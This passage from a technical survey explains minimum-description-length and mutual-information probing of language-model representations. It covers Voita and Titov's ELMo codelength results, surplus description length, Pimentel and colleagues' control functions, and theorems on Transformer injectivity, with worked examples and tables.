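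The variational code takes advantage of this by replacing the single set of weights with a distribution β, which is wide for weights that hardly matter and narrow for those that do. The sender draws weights at random from β and transmits them at a cost of −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) bits. Drawing them requires −log₂(β(θ) εᵐ) random bits, and the sender can take these from some other message that is waiting to be sent. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, he can repeat the training, work out β and recover the other message. Those bits were therefore not wasted, and the sender may subtract them. The precision ε cancels, and the average net cost of the weights is

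E[log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ)] = KL(β ‖ α)

This is known as the bits-back argument. Adding the average cost of the labels gives the variational codelength:

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Both averages are over weights drawn from β. Training the probe means choosing β to minimize the whole sum. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that the resulting description length is an upper bound on the shortest one, since a better choice of β might give a shorter description.

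For example, a single weight might have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the weight is irrelevant to the labels, β can equal the prior, and encoding the weight takes no bits. If the weight has to be close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, encoding it takes 3.3 bits. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits.

Voita and Titov took their priors from a network compression method by Christos Louizos and colleagues. With these priors, training tends to remove whole units from the probe, so the remaining architecture also indicates how complex a probe the task needs.

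### The online code

The online code involves no transmission of weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights, the training procedure and a series of block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both people then train a probe on those labels and, because they follow the same procedure, obtain the same weights θ₁. The sender uses this probe to encode the second block, and the receiver uses his copy to decode it. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, use it for the third block, and continue to the end. The total is

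t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations)

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1.

Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the boundary each time. This gave eleven blocks, the last three ending at 25, 50 and 100 per cent. On the Penn Treebank, the first block contains about 950 labels and takes 5.2 kilobits to encode. The procedure requires ten ordinary probes, each tested on labels it has not seen. Memorising labels therefore shortens the code only if doing so helps the probe predict later ones.

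A small example shows why the speed of learning matters. Suppose there are 16 labels, each with two possible values, split into blocks that end at labels 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table compares a representation the probe learns from quickly with one it learns from slowly. Each probability is the one the probe gives to the correct label.

| Labels | Fast: probability | Fast: bits | Slow: probability | Slow: bits |
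|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe | 2.00 | no probe | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. A researcher who compared only the final quality of the two probes would find no difference between the representations, but one codelength is almost twice the other.

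The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov estimate one by taking the online codelength and subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data. If such a probe also gave every correct label in the example a probability of 0.95, sending the 16 labels to someone who already had the probe would take 1.2 bits. The remaining 2.7 bits for the fast representation and 6.4 bits for the slow one are the extra bits needed to learn the probe.

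### Codelengths for the layers of ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the same ELMo model and the same random-label control task. Their main probe was the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, which Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. The table gives accuracy on the test sentences in per cent and codelength in kilobits. Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the codelength.

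| ELMo layer and labels | Accuracy | Variational code | Compression | Online code | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer, real tags | 93.7 | 163 | 31.32 | 173 | 29.5 |
| Word layer, random tags | 96.3 | 267 | 19.09 | 302 | 16.87 |
| Layer 1, real tags | 97.5 | 85 | 59.76 | 96 | 53.06 |
| Layer 1, random tags | 91.9 | 470 | 10.85 | 515 | 9.89 |
| Layer 2, real tags | 97.3 | 103 | 49.67 | 115 | 44.3 |
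| Layer 2, random tags | 89.4 | 612 | 8.33 | 717 | 7.11 |

The compression ratios are as published. They imply a uniform code length of about 5,100 kilobits, slightly less than the 5,217 kilobits needed to encode 950,028 labels, each one of 45 tags.

Layer 1 represents part of speech better than layer 2 when measured by codelength. The accuracies differ by 0.2 points, but layer 2 needs a variational code 21 per cent longer. The ranking by selectivity is the reverse because selectivity also depends on the control task, whereas Voita and Titov compared the layers on the real task alone. Subtracting the variational codelengths of the two tasks, as Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracies, would give a difference of 385 kilobits for layer 1 and 509 for layer 2, putting layer 2 first.

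Codelength also doesn't resolve Hewitt and Liang's worry about word identity. The control codes get longer from the word layer upwards, so the probe has more trouble recovering the word from higher layers. A probe on layer 1 could therefore have a short code partly because it quickly learns which common words have which tags. The measurement shows that part of speech is easier to extract from layer 1, but not whether the probe gets it from the word's identity or from its role in the sentence.

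At the word layer, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones, but the codelengths are also longer. Voita and Titov take this as a case in which accuracy is wrong and MDL is right. That seems too harsh on accuracy. Higher accuracy on the random tags is to be expected, because the word layer identifies the word, which is all the control task requires, but lacks the context that the real task sometimes needs. Codelength also reflects how much harder the random tags are to learn, since the sender must convey thousands of unrelated facts. The paper describes the control codes as at least twice as long as the real ones, but at the word layer the variational code is only 64 per cent longer.

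### Pruned probes and stability

Training with the variational code removed most of the probe. The next table shows how many of the 1,024 input components and 1,000 units per hidden layer remained.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| Layer 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| Layer 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

On layer 1, the pruned probe for real tags has about 40,000 weights and the one for random tags about 307,000. Hewitt and Liang shrank their hidden layers by hand to find the size with the best selectivity, whereas here training determines the size. The probe for real tags on the word layer is the smallest, although that layer has the longest of the three codes for real tags. The probe's rule is simple but leaves many labels uncertain, and each uncertain label takes more bits to send.

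Voita and Titov then tested ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units each. At the word layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational codelength for real tags ranged from 82 to 85 kilobits on layer 1 and from 99 to 103 on layer 2. The online codelength varied more, from 87 to 96 kilobits on layer 1 and from 107 to 116 on layer 2, but the ranges for the two layers still did not overlap.

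The control codes were much less stable. On layer 2, the variational code for random tags ranged from 611 to 875 kilobits and the online code from 696 to 1,016, and the smallest probes produced the longest codes. A probe with 50 hidden units has little capacity to memorize thousands of arbitrary tags. The stability on real tags therefore seems to depend on the task being easy enough for even the smallest of these probes.

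They also repeated the main experiment with five random seeds. Accuracy was 97.48 per cent on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2 with one seed, but 97.38 and 97.48 with another, which reversed the order of the layers. The codelengths of the two layers remained well apart for every seed. This is probably the best practical argument for the method, since Peters and colleagues had based their conclusion about syntax on an accuracy gap not much larger than the variation between seeds.

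### Trained and random networks

In the other test, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a partly untrained copy, which kept the trained word layer but had random orthonormal matrices in place of all the weights above it. They used seven "edge probing" tasks, in which the probe receives only the vectors of one or two marked stretches of text. The tasks include identifying semantic roles, such as who performed an action, and coreference, which means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Each cell of the table gives the variational codelength and then the online codelength, in kilobits. The table includes only layer 1 of the random model because the results for layer 2 differ by less than 1 per cent.

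| Task | Word layer | Trained layer 1 | Trained layer 2 | Random layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 / 462 | 209 / 192 | 252 / 216 | 273 / 294 |
| Phrase types | 1,181 / 1,149 | 603 / 570 | 719 / 680 | 877 / 1,081 |
| Dependency labels | 158 / 175 | 80 / 74 | 94 / 82 | 103 / 106 |
| Named entities | 40 / 40 | 27 / 27 | 30 / 26 | 34 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 411 / 381 | 228 / 212 | 272 / 245 | 306 / 365 |
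| Coreference | 57.4 / 60 | 50.3 / 51 | 56.8 / 55 | 54.5 / 65 |
| Semantic relations | 11.5 / 15.9 | 8.0 / 8.8 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 9.7 / 11.8 |

The part-of-speech figures are not comparable to the earlier ones because this corpus has more than two million labels and 48 tags. Layer 1 again has a shorter codelength than layer 2 under both codes.

Training shortens the code in every comparison except coreference with the variational code, where the code is longer for the trained layer 2 than for the random network. The variational code supports Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks, but the online code is slightly shorter on layer 2 for named entities and semantic relations. The two codes usually agree, except when the layers' results are close.

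For part of speech, codelength separates the trained network from the random one more sharply in relative terms than accuracy does, but less sharply than error rate does. At layer 1, the probe labels 97.8 per cent of tokens correctly on the trained network and 95.7 per cent on the random one, so the error rate almost doubles, from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent. The random network's variational code is 31 per cent longer and its online code 53 per cent longer. Random mixing of context also helps the probe, as Zhang and Bowman had found. Compared with the word layer, the random layer 1 saves 210 kilobits of variational code and the trained one saves 274.

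The general agreement between the codes surprised Voita and Titov, because Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier had compared them on image datasets in 2018 and argued that the variational code compressed very poorly. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method may explain the difference. In their own results, neither code is always shorter. They recommend the online code for convenience, because it works with standard probes, and the variational code for inspecting the pruned architecture.

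### Choices that remain with the experimenter

Voita and Titov concluded that MDL probes need no hyperparameter search. Their results across ten settings are good evidence that the depth and width of an MLP make little difference to the ranking of ELMo's layers. But all ten probes are MLPs with at least 50 hidden units, and all use the same optimiser and initial learning rate. The experiment does not include a linear probe, which was the most common alternative.

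Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) observe in *Conditional probing* that the experimenter must still choose a probe family, but accept that its exact form may matter less than in ordinary probing. The choice is hard to avoid because if a network stored a property in a form that no linear probe can read, a code based on linear probes would stay long however much data the sender had.

The variational code also depends on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) consider this a fundamental problem in *Pareto Probing*, because a researcher can choose a prior that makes almost any probe look simple. The earlier example with normal priors can be extended to two probes, one that needs a single weight near 10 and one that needs three weights near 1, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the large weight takes 75 bits and the three small ones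 take 10 in total. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10, the large weight takes 6.6 bits and the small ones take 18, so the first probe now has the shorter code. Under a normal prior, even dividing a network's vectors by ten would change the codelength, because the probe would need larger weights to give the same output. The ten settings do not address this objection, because they vary the architecture but not the kind of prior.

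The online code has no explicit prior, but the starting weights, optimiser and learning rate have a similar effect because they determine which patterns the probe learns from the first few hundred labels. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest online code by running 100 trials with different learning rates, batch sizes, dropout rates and other options.

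Such tuning is easier to justify here than in ordinary probing. Every setting gives a valid code, so every codelength is an upper bound on the shortest one, and a researcher can keep the lowest. In principle the sender would have to tell the receiver which of the 100 settings to use, but this takes less than 7 bits. Hewitt and Liang had no comparable rule for deciding how much accuracy to give up for selectivity. A fair comparison of two representations still requires tuning both equally, as with any other score.

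### Dataset size and surplus description length

A further objection is that the ranking of representations can depend on the amount of labelled data. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels used to train it. Ordinary probing measures this loss at one dataset size, n. The online codelength is approximately the area under the curve from zero to n, and mutual information corresponds to the loss that an ideal probe would approach with unlimited data. If the curves for two representations cross, the ranking by accuracy or codelength can change with n.

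Their theoretical example uses strings of d random bits. The label indicates whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd or even, and the probe is not given those positions. One representation is the label itself, flipped with probability α, and the other is the original string. The noisy label is useful immediately but never allows perfect prediction. The probe gains nothing from the original string until it has seen about d different examples, after which it can solve a system of equations and predict every label.

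With d = 100 and α = 0.1, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode given the noisy copy. Given the original strings, the first 100 or so labels take 1 bit each and the rest take almost none. The noisy copy therefore gives a shorter codelength than the original strings for a dataset of 100 labels (about 47 bits versus 100), but a longer one for 1,000 labels (about 470 bits versus 100).

Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on real data. With 60 labelled images of handwritten digits, the representation from an autoencoder trained on the digits gave the shortest codelength. With 31,936 images, the representation from a network trained on photographs of objects gave the shortest, by a factor of more than two.

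Codelength also grows without limit as labels are added, if the representation leaves any uncertainty about them. If the 16-label example continued to 1,000 labels, with the probes still giving each correct label a probability of 0.95, both codes would grow by 73 bits, to 77 and 80. The ratio between them would then barely reflect the difference in learning speed.

Surplus description length counts only the cost of learning. The researcher specifies a loss ε that is good enough for the purpose, and the measure adds up the amounts by which the probe's expected loss exceeds it:

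SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels. Once the probe reaches the target loss, further data add nothing to the surplus unless the loss rises again. In the 16-label example, with ε set to the code length of a label predicted with probability 0.95, the surplus is 2.7 bits for the fast representation and 6.4 for the slow one, whether the dataset has 16 labels or 1,000. If there are too few data to reach the target, the measured surplus is only a lower bound. A second measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches the target.

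Whitney and colleagues tested these measures on ELMo, using the same part-of-speech task and probe design as Voita and Titov. They reported codelengths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and used a target loss of 0.1.

| Labels available | Measure | Word layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
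| 474,838 | Surplus description length | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Labels needed to reach the target | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 labels, the word layer has the shortest code, probably because a probe can learn the tags of a few common words more easily when the vectors contain nothing else. With 474,838 labels, it has by far the longest. The objection is therefore correct when comparing the word layer with the contextual layers. It doesn't overturn the result for the contextual layers, since layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2 at both sizes, though by less than 1 per cent at the smaller one.

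At the larger size, layer 2's codelength is 24 per cent longer than layer 1's, but its surplus is 2.6 times as large. That factor is only a rough guide, because the final losses of layers 1 and 2, 0.08 and 0.09, are just below the target. Layer 2 would not have reached a target of 0.085. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the target, ε, to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. They also acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe and its training procedure.

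### MDL probes in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work using the method reports a normalised codelength. Pagani and colleagues studied Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series, by feeding it pure sine waves and probing its layers for the waves' frequency. They report one minus the ratio of the codelength to the uniform codelength, because raw codelengths depend on the number of samples. Normalising reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. In the 16-label example, the compression ratio for the fast representation is 4.2 with 16 labels and 13 with 1,000, because the extra bits needed early in learning are spread over more labels, so ratios from datasets of very different sizes are not directly comparable.

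In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) compare seven languages. They trained small Transformers to inflect words written in phonetic symbols, then used the online code to probe for features of the sounds, such as whether a consonant is voiced. Features that matter locally, such as the loss of voicing at the end of Turkish words, compressed well from the vectors of individual sounds. Vowel harmony, which links vowels across a whole word, was easier to extract from the encoder's contextual output. When they shuffled the labels, all compression scores fell below 1, meaning that the code was longer than it would have been without a probe. This can happen because a probe trained on meaningless labels makes confident wrong predictions about the next block.

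*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies the online code to explanations instead of representations. A highlight explanation scores each word of a prompt for its influence on the model's answer. Sun and colleagues gave a small probe the five highest scores and had it predict whether the model had answered from the supplied text or from memory. They preferred bits per answer to mutual information alone because mutual information estimates tend to overfit. When the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned, two widely used methods, one based on gradients and one on attention, left about 91 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer's source.

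The closest descendant of surplus description length concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a particular task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the model already had or teaches it a new one. This matters for safety, because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability. Surplus description length is difficult to use here, since it requires an effectively unlimited supply of data and a target that may be unknown. Donoway and colleagues replace the target with the loss that the finished model achieves on test data:

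EDL = online codelength − n × (test loss of the finished model)

This is nearly the same as Voita and Titov's estimate of how many bits it takes to learn a probe, but it is applied to the whole language model and uses test data instead of training data. In the paper's toy models, the value is near zero when labels are drawn at random for each example, because the model learns nothing from them that carries over to new examples. Donoway and colleagues also warn that online codelengths depend on the order of the examples, and advise using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

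Another common use is to check whether a network still encodes information its developers tried to remove, in which case a long code is the desired result. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to hide attributes such as gender, race and age from a second network trained to detect them. They reported codelength alongside the usual probe scores and found that the codes for these attributes were much longer than after ordinary fine-tuning.

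Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how well gender compresses at each layer of BERT and several similar models, using nearly 400,000 biographies. Compression fell through most of the network, at one point below that of a randomly initialised model, then rose to its highest value in the last layer. Some debiasing methods reduced gender bias in the models' outputs but made gender easier to extract from their internal representations. The models may have stopped using gender information they still encoded, but codelength cannot confirm this because it measures only how easily a probe can extract the information.

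## Probing as estimating mutual information

Voita and Titov made the difficulty of learning a probe part of its score. Shortly afterwards, Pimentel and colleagues wrote that they thought researchers should ignore that difficulty and the size of the probe. In their view, the amount a representation encodes about a linguistic property is the mutual information between the two, and the probe that predicts best gives the best estimate of it. They then proved that, if every representation is unique, BERT's output contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself, which means that an accurate estimate reveals very little about BERT.

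### A lower bound from the probe's cross-entropy

Let T be a token's tag and R its representation, so that the mutual information is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). The entropy H(T) does not depend on the network, and a researcher can estimate it by counting tags. The conditional entropy H(T | R) depends on the true probabilities p, for which a probe can only substitute its estimates q. Since −log p equals −log q − log(p/q), averaging both sides over the tokens gives

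H(T | R) = H_q(T | R) − KL(p ‖ q)

where H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy. The divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In the earlier example with equal numbers of nouns and verbs, the mutual information was 0.53 bits. The probe that gave the likelier tag a probability of 70 per cent had a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, which yields an estimate of 0.36. A probe that gave it 85 per cent would have a cross-entropy of 0.48 and yield 0.52. Apart from sampling error, no probe's estimate can exceed 0.53, so the highest estimate is the closest, whatever the size of the probe that produced it. The argument favours the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text rather than the most accurate one. Accuracy can't separate the two probes in the example, since both are right 90 per cent of the time.

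Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. For a probe, learning the task means approximating p(t | r), the probability of the tag t given the vector r. This helps on new text only to the extent that r determines t. The probe may learn from the labelled corpus that "the" is a determiner, but it can use that fact only if the vector identifies the word as "the".

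### Control functions and the gain over word identity

For their baseline, Pimentel and colleagues kept the real labels and applied a control function c to the representation. The data-processing inequality guarantees that

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Their control functions have two steps. One recovers the word type from the contextual vector, and the other looks up a fixed vector for that type, which is the same in every sentence. Only the word's identity remains. The gain is the information lost in this way:

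gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The entropy of the tags cancels when one mutual information is subtracted from the other. Since c(R) can be computed from R, the two together carry no more information than R alone, so the gain is the information R adds about the tag once c(R) is known. If "love" were a noun half the time and a verb the other half, knowing only the word type would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the tag, and a contextual vector that determined the tag would gain the whole bit. For "the", the gain is almost zero because the word type already nearly determines the tag.

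Estimating the gain takes two probes, one trained on R and one on c(R). The estimate is the control probe's cross-entropy minus the other probe's, and it contains both of their errors:

estimated gain = true gain − KL_R + KL_c(R)

The estimated gain can be too small if the probe on the representation is poor, or too large if the probe on the control is poor, so it is no longer a lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues derived an upper and a lower bound on the true gain, but each contains one of the unknown divergences. In practice, they trained both probes to the lowest cross-entropy they could reach.

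### Why BERT's output is exactly as informative as the sentence

The proof assumes that BERT never gives the same vector to two tokens in different sentences or at different positions. Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the sequence of vectors that BERT computes from it. Processing S cannot add information about T, so I(T; S) is at least I(T; BERT(S)).

By the assumption, each sequence of vectors belongs to only one sentence, so some function maps the vectors back to their sentence, even if it is only an enormous table listing every sentence beside its vectors. Applying this function is also a form of processing, so its output, S, cannot contain more information about T than BERT(S) does. Hence I(T; BERT(S)) is at least I(T; S), and the two quantities are equal.

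The proof uses only one fact about BERT, that it represents different sentences differently. The result therefore applies equally to an untrained network, or to a vector that stores the sentence letter by letter. It also applies to the vector of a single token, if that vector identifies both the sentence and the token's position in it.

If the vectors in ELMo's layers 1 and 2 are all unique, the two layers tie on mutual information, because each has exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. The word layer has less, because a token's vector there depends only on its spelling.

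With perfect probes, the gain over word identity becomes I(T; S) − I(T; W), where W is the word type. This difference measures how much the rest of the sentence helps determine the tag of a known word. The formula contains no term for the network, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe gives insight into language but not into the representation. They doubted whether probing made sense as a scientific endeavour.

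Results from real probes can still be informative. When two representations have the same mutual information with the tags, any difference between their probes' cross-entropies is a difference in divergence, which indicates how closely a given kind of probe, trained on a given amount of text, can approximate the true distribution of tags given each representation. The theorem also leaves open whether the network has analysed the grammar and whether it uses that analysis.

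Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract. They urged others to define ease of extraction rigorously but didn't attempt this themselves. They noted that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if that layer is wide enough.

This concession undermines their own advice about choosing probes. As the probe improves, the estimate approaches a number that is the same for every network that gives each input a unique representation. A researcher who keeps improving the probe will eventually remove the differences between networks that the experiment was supposed to measure.

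### Whether representations are unique

Pimentel and colleagues supported their assumption with a counting argument. Sentences can be listed one after another, while the possible vectors form a continuum, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector. This would be right if the vectors were independent random draws. But a network could give every sentence the same vector even with a continuum of vectors available. The argument therefore shows that a network could give each sentence a unique vector, but it doesn't show that a trained network does so.

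Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) gave a proof of injectivity for decoder-only Transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem concerns the function from a prompt to the vector at its last token. In decoder-only Transformers, the design used in GPT-2 and Llama, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

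The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. The network is built from smooth (real-analytic) operations, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Weights drawn at random from, say, a normal distribution therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves the property with probability one, because a step of gradient descent almost never squeezes a region with volume into a set with no volume.

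Von Strauss (2025) extended the argument to each layer separately in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) includes a similar proof for each layer of a Transformer with random weights. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), even the model's output probabilities identify the prompt. Mutual information with the whole input therefore cannot distinguish one layer from another, or a trained network from an untrained one.

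These theorems do not cover BERT, which uses context on both sides, or ELMo's LSTMs. For decoder-only models, the assumption is false in the form Pimentel and colleagues gave it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a token's vector in such a model depends only on the text up to that token. "Love" therefore has the same vector in "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", although it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. The last token's vector still identifies the whole sentence, as does the full sequence of vectors, but a probe that tags each token from its own vector has less information than the sentence provides.

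The experimental evidence for injectivity is strong on ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested. They counted two vectors as identical if they were within one millionth of each other, and the closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no match in more than 343 billion comparisons per model.

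Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from the vectors. Their algorithm works from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens at each position until one produces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. A version that tried candidates in random order took more than an hour. Both versions need the vectors at all positions. The last vector alone also contains enough information to determine the whole prompt, but they left an efficient way of recovering it to future work.

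The theorems ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers, as Pimentel and colleagues did. Rounding cannot make two vectors equal if it moves each by less than half the distance between them. Von Strauss rounded the vectors of several models and found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the vectors.

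Some inputs also produce nearly identical vectors without deliberate rounding. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that when sequences differ only in how often the last token is repeated, their final vectors get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, if information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. This is compatible with injectivity, which guarantees only that the distance is above zero.

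Such collisions probably matter little for part of speech. Long strings of one digit are not ordinary sentences, and a collision destroys information about tags only if the colliding inputs have different tags. For representations that depend on the whole sentence, the equal-information result is therefore likely to be nearly true of ordinary text.

Nikolaou and colleagues consider injectivity a sound foundation for probing, because a probe's failure cannot then be due to missing information. But injectivity also means that the whole input can always be recovered in principle, so the success of an unrestricted probe is not evidence that the network has done any grammatical analysis.

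### Estimates for eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested their method on multilingual BERT. They used corpora from Universal Dependencies, which annotates many languages in one scheme, with 13 to 16 part-of-speech tags per language. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data.

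The main control replaced each BERT vector with the word's fastText vector. FastText is an earlier method that gives each word type one vector, built partly from the word's character sequences. The table gives all quantities in bits. The BERT and fastText columns show the uncertainty about part of speech that remains once the vector is known, and the last column shows the gain for dependency labels. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

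| Language | Training tokens | Tag entropy | Given BERT | Given fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
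| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

For part of speech, BERT beats fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, it beats fastText in all eleven, and the largest gain, in English, is about 12 per cent of the label entropy. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that most of what a tagger needs is in the word itself, and that part of speech is a poor task for studying contextual representations.

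The percentages understate BERT's contribution. Pimentel and colleagues divide each gain by the total entropy, but any word vector removes most of that entropy. The English gain of 0.16 bits is 4.4 per cent of the tag entropy but 41 per cent of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. For English dependency labels, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and BERT removes more than half of it.

The negative gains are estimation errors, because the data-processing inequality means BERT's vectors cannot have less information than the word identities they contain. The estimated gain falls below zero when the BERT probe's divergence exceeds the fastText probe's by more than the true gain. In Turkish, the fastText probe shows that word identity leaves at most 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so a perfect probe on BERT would leave no more than that. The best of the 50 probes left 0.36 bits, so apart from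 sampling error, it must have missed at least 0.13 bits that were available in its input.

Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative gains to the difficulty of learning to recover word identity from a finite training set. Corpus size cannot be the whole explanation, since Marathi has the smallest corpus and a positive gain, while Finnish has over 160,000 training tokens and a negative one. (The Marathi test set has only 412 tokens, so the estimate for Marathi is shaky.) All of the six languages with negative gains except Indonesian mark much of their grammar with suffixes. FastText's character sequences capture suffixes directly, which may have made its vectors easier to learn from. But Korean also uses many suffixes, and it has the largest positive gain.

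Another control in the same experiment shows how large these errors can be. In this control, each word type had an arbitrary vector, which the probe could adjust during training. As long as every type has a different vector, these vectors have the same mutual information with the tags as fastText's. But in English they left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the tags, compared with 0.39 for fastText's. This difference of 0.25 bits is larger than BERT's gain over fastText, and the difference in Turkish is 0.65 bits. A probe can learn nothing from an arbitrary vector about a word missing from its training data, whereas a fastText vector resembles those of similarly spelled words.

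The experiment therefore measures ease of extraction at least as much as mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues similarly took the negative gains as further evidence that ease of extraction needs to be defined.

### Zhu and Rudzicz's defence of the dichotomy

Zhu and Rudzicz replied later in 2020 that Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy was valid, because a low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a well-fitted probe. In the noun-verb example, the imperfect probe has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits on a representation that leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A perfect probe would get the same score on a worse representation that leaves 0.64 bits.

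If a researcher compares ELMo's two contextual layers and both have the same mutual information with the tags, any difference in cross-entropy between their probes comes from how well the probes fit.

But the argument doesn't establish Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy. The cross-entropy can never fall below H(T) − I(T; R), so a good fit cannot make up for an uninformative representation. As Pimentel and colleagues maintained, a low cross-entropy always requires high mutual information. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network or the probe had worked out the grammar. Measuring mutual information cannot settle this, because the unprocessed sentence has at least as much mutual information with the labels as any representation of it does.

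Zhu and Rudzicz also objected to choosing probes by cross-entropy alone. This objection fails for a single representation, because the entropy and the mutual information are then fixed, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy also has the smallest divergence.

### Whether control tasks and control functions are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz further claimed that Hewitt and Liang's control task and Pimentel and colleagues' control function are equivalent ways to select a probe. Let C be the random label in the control task. With both criteria measured in bits,

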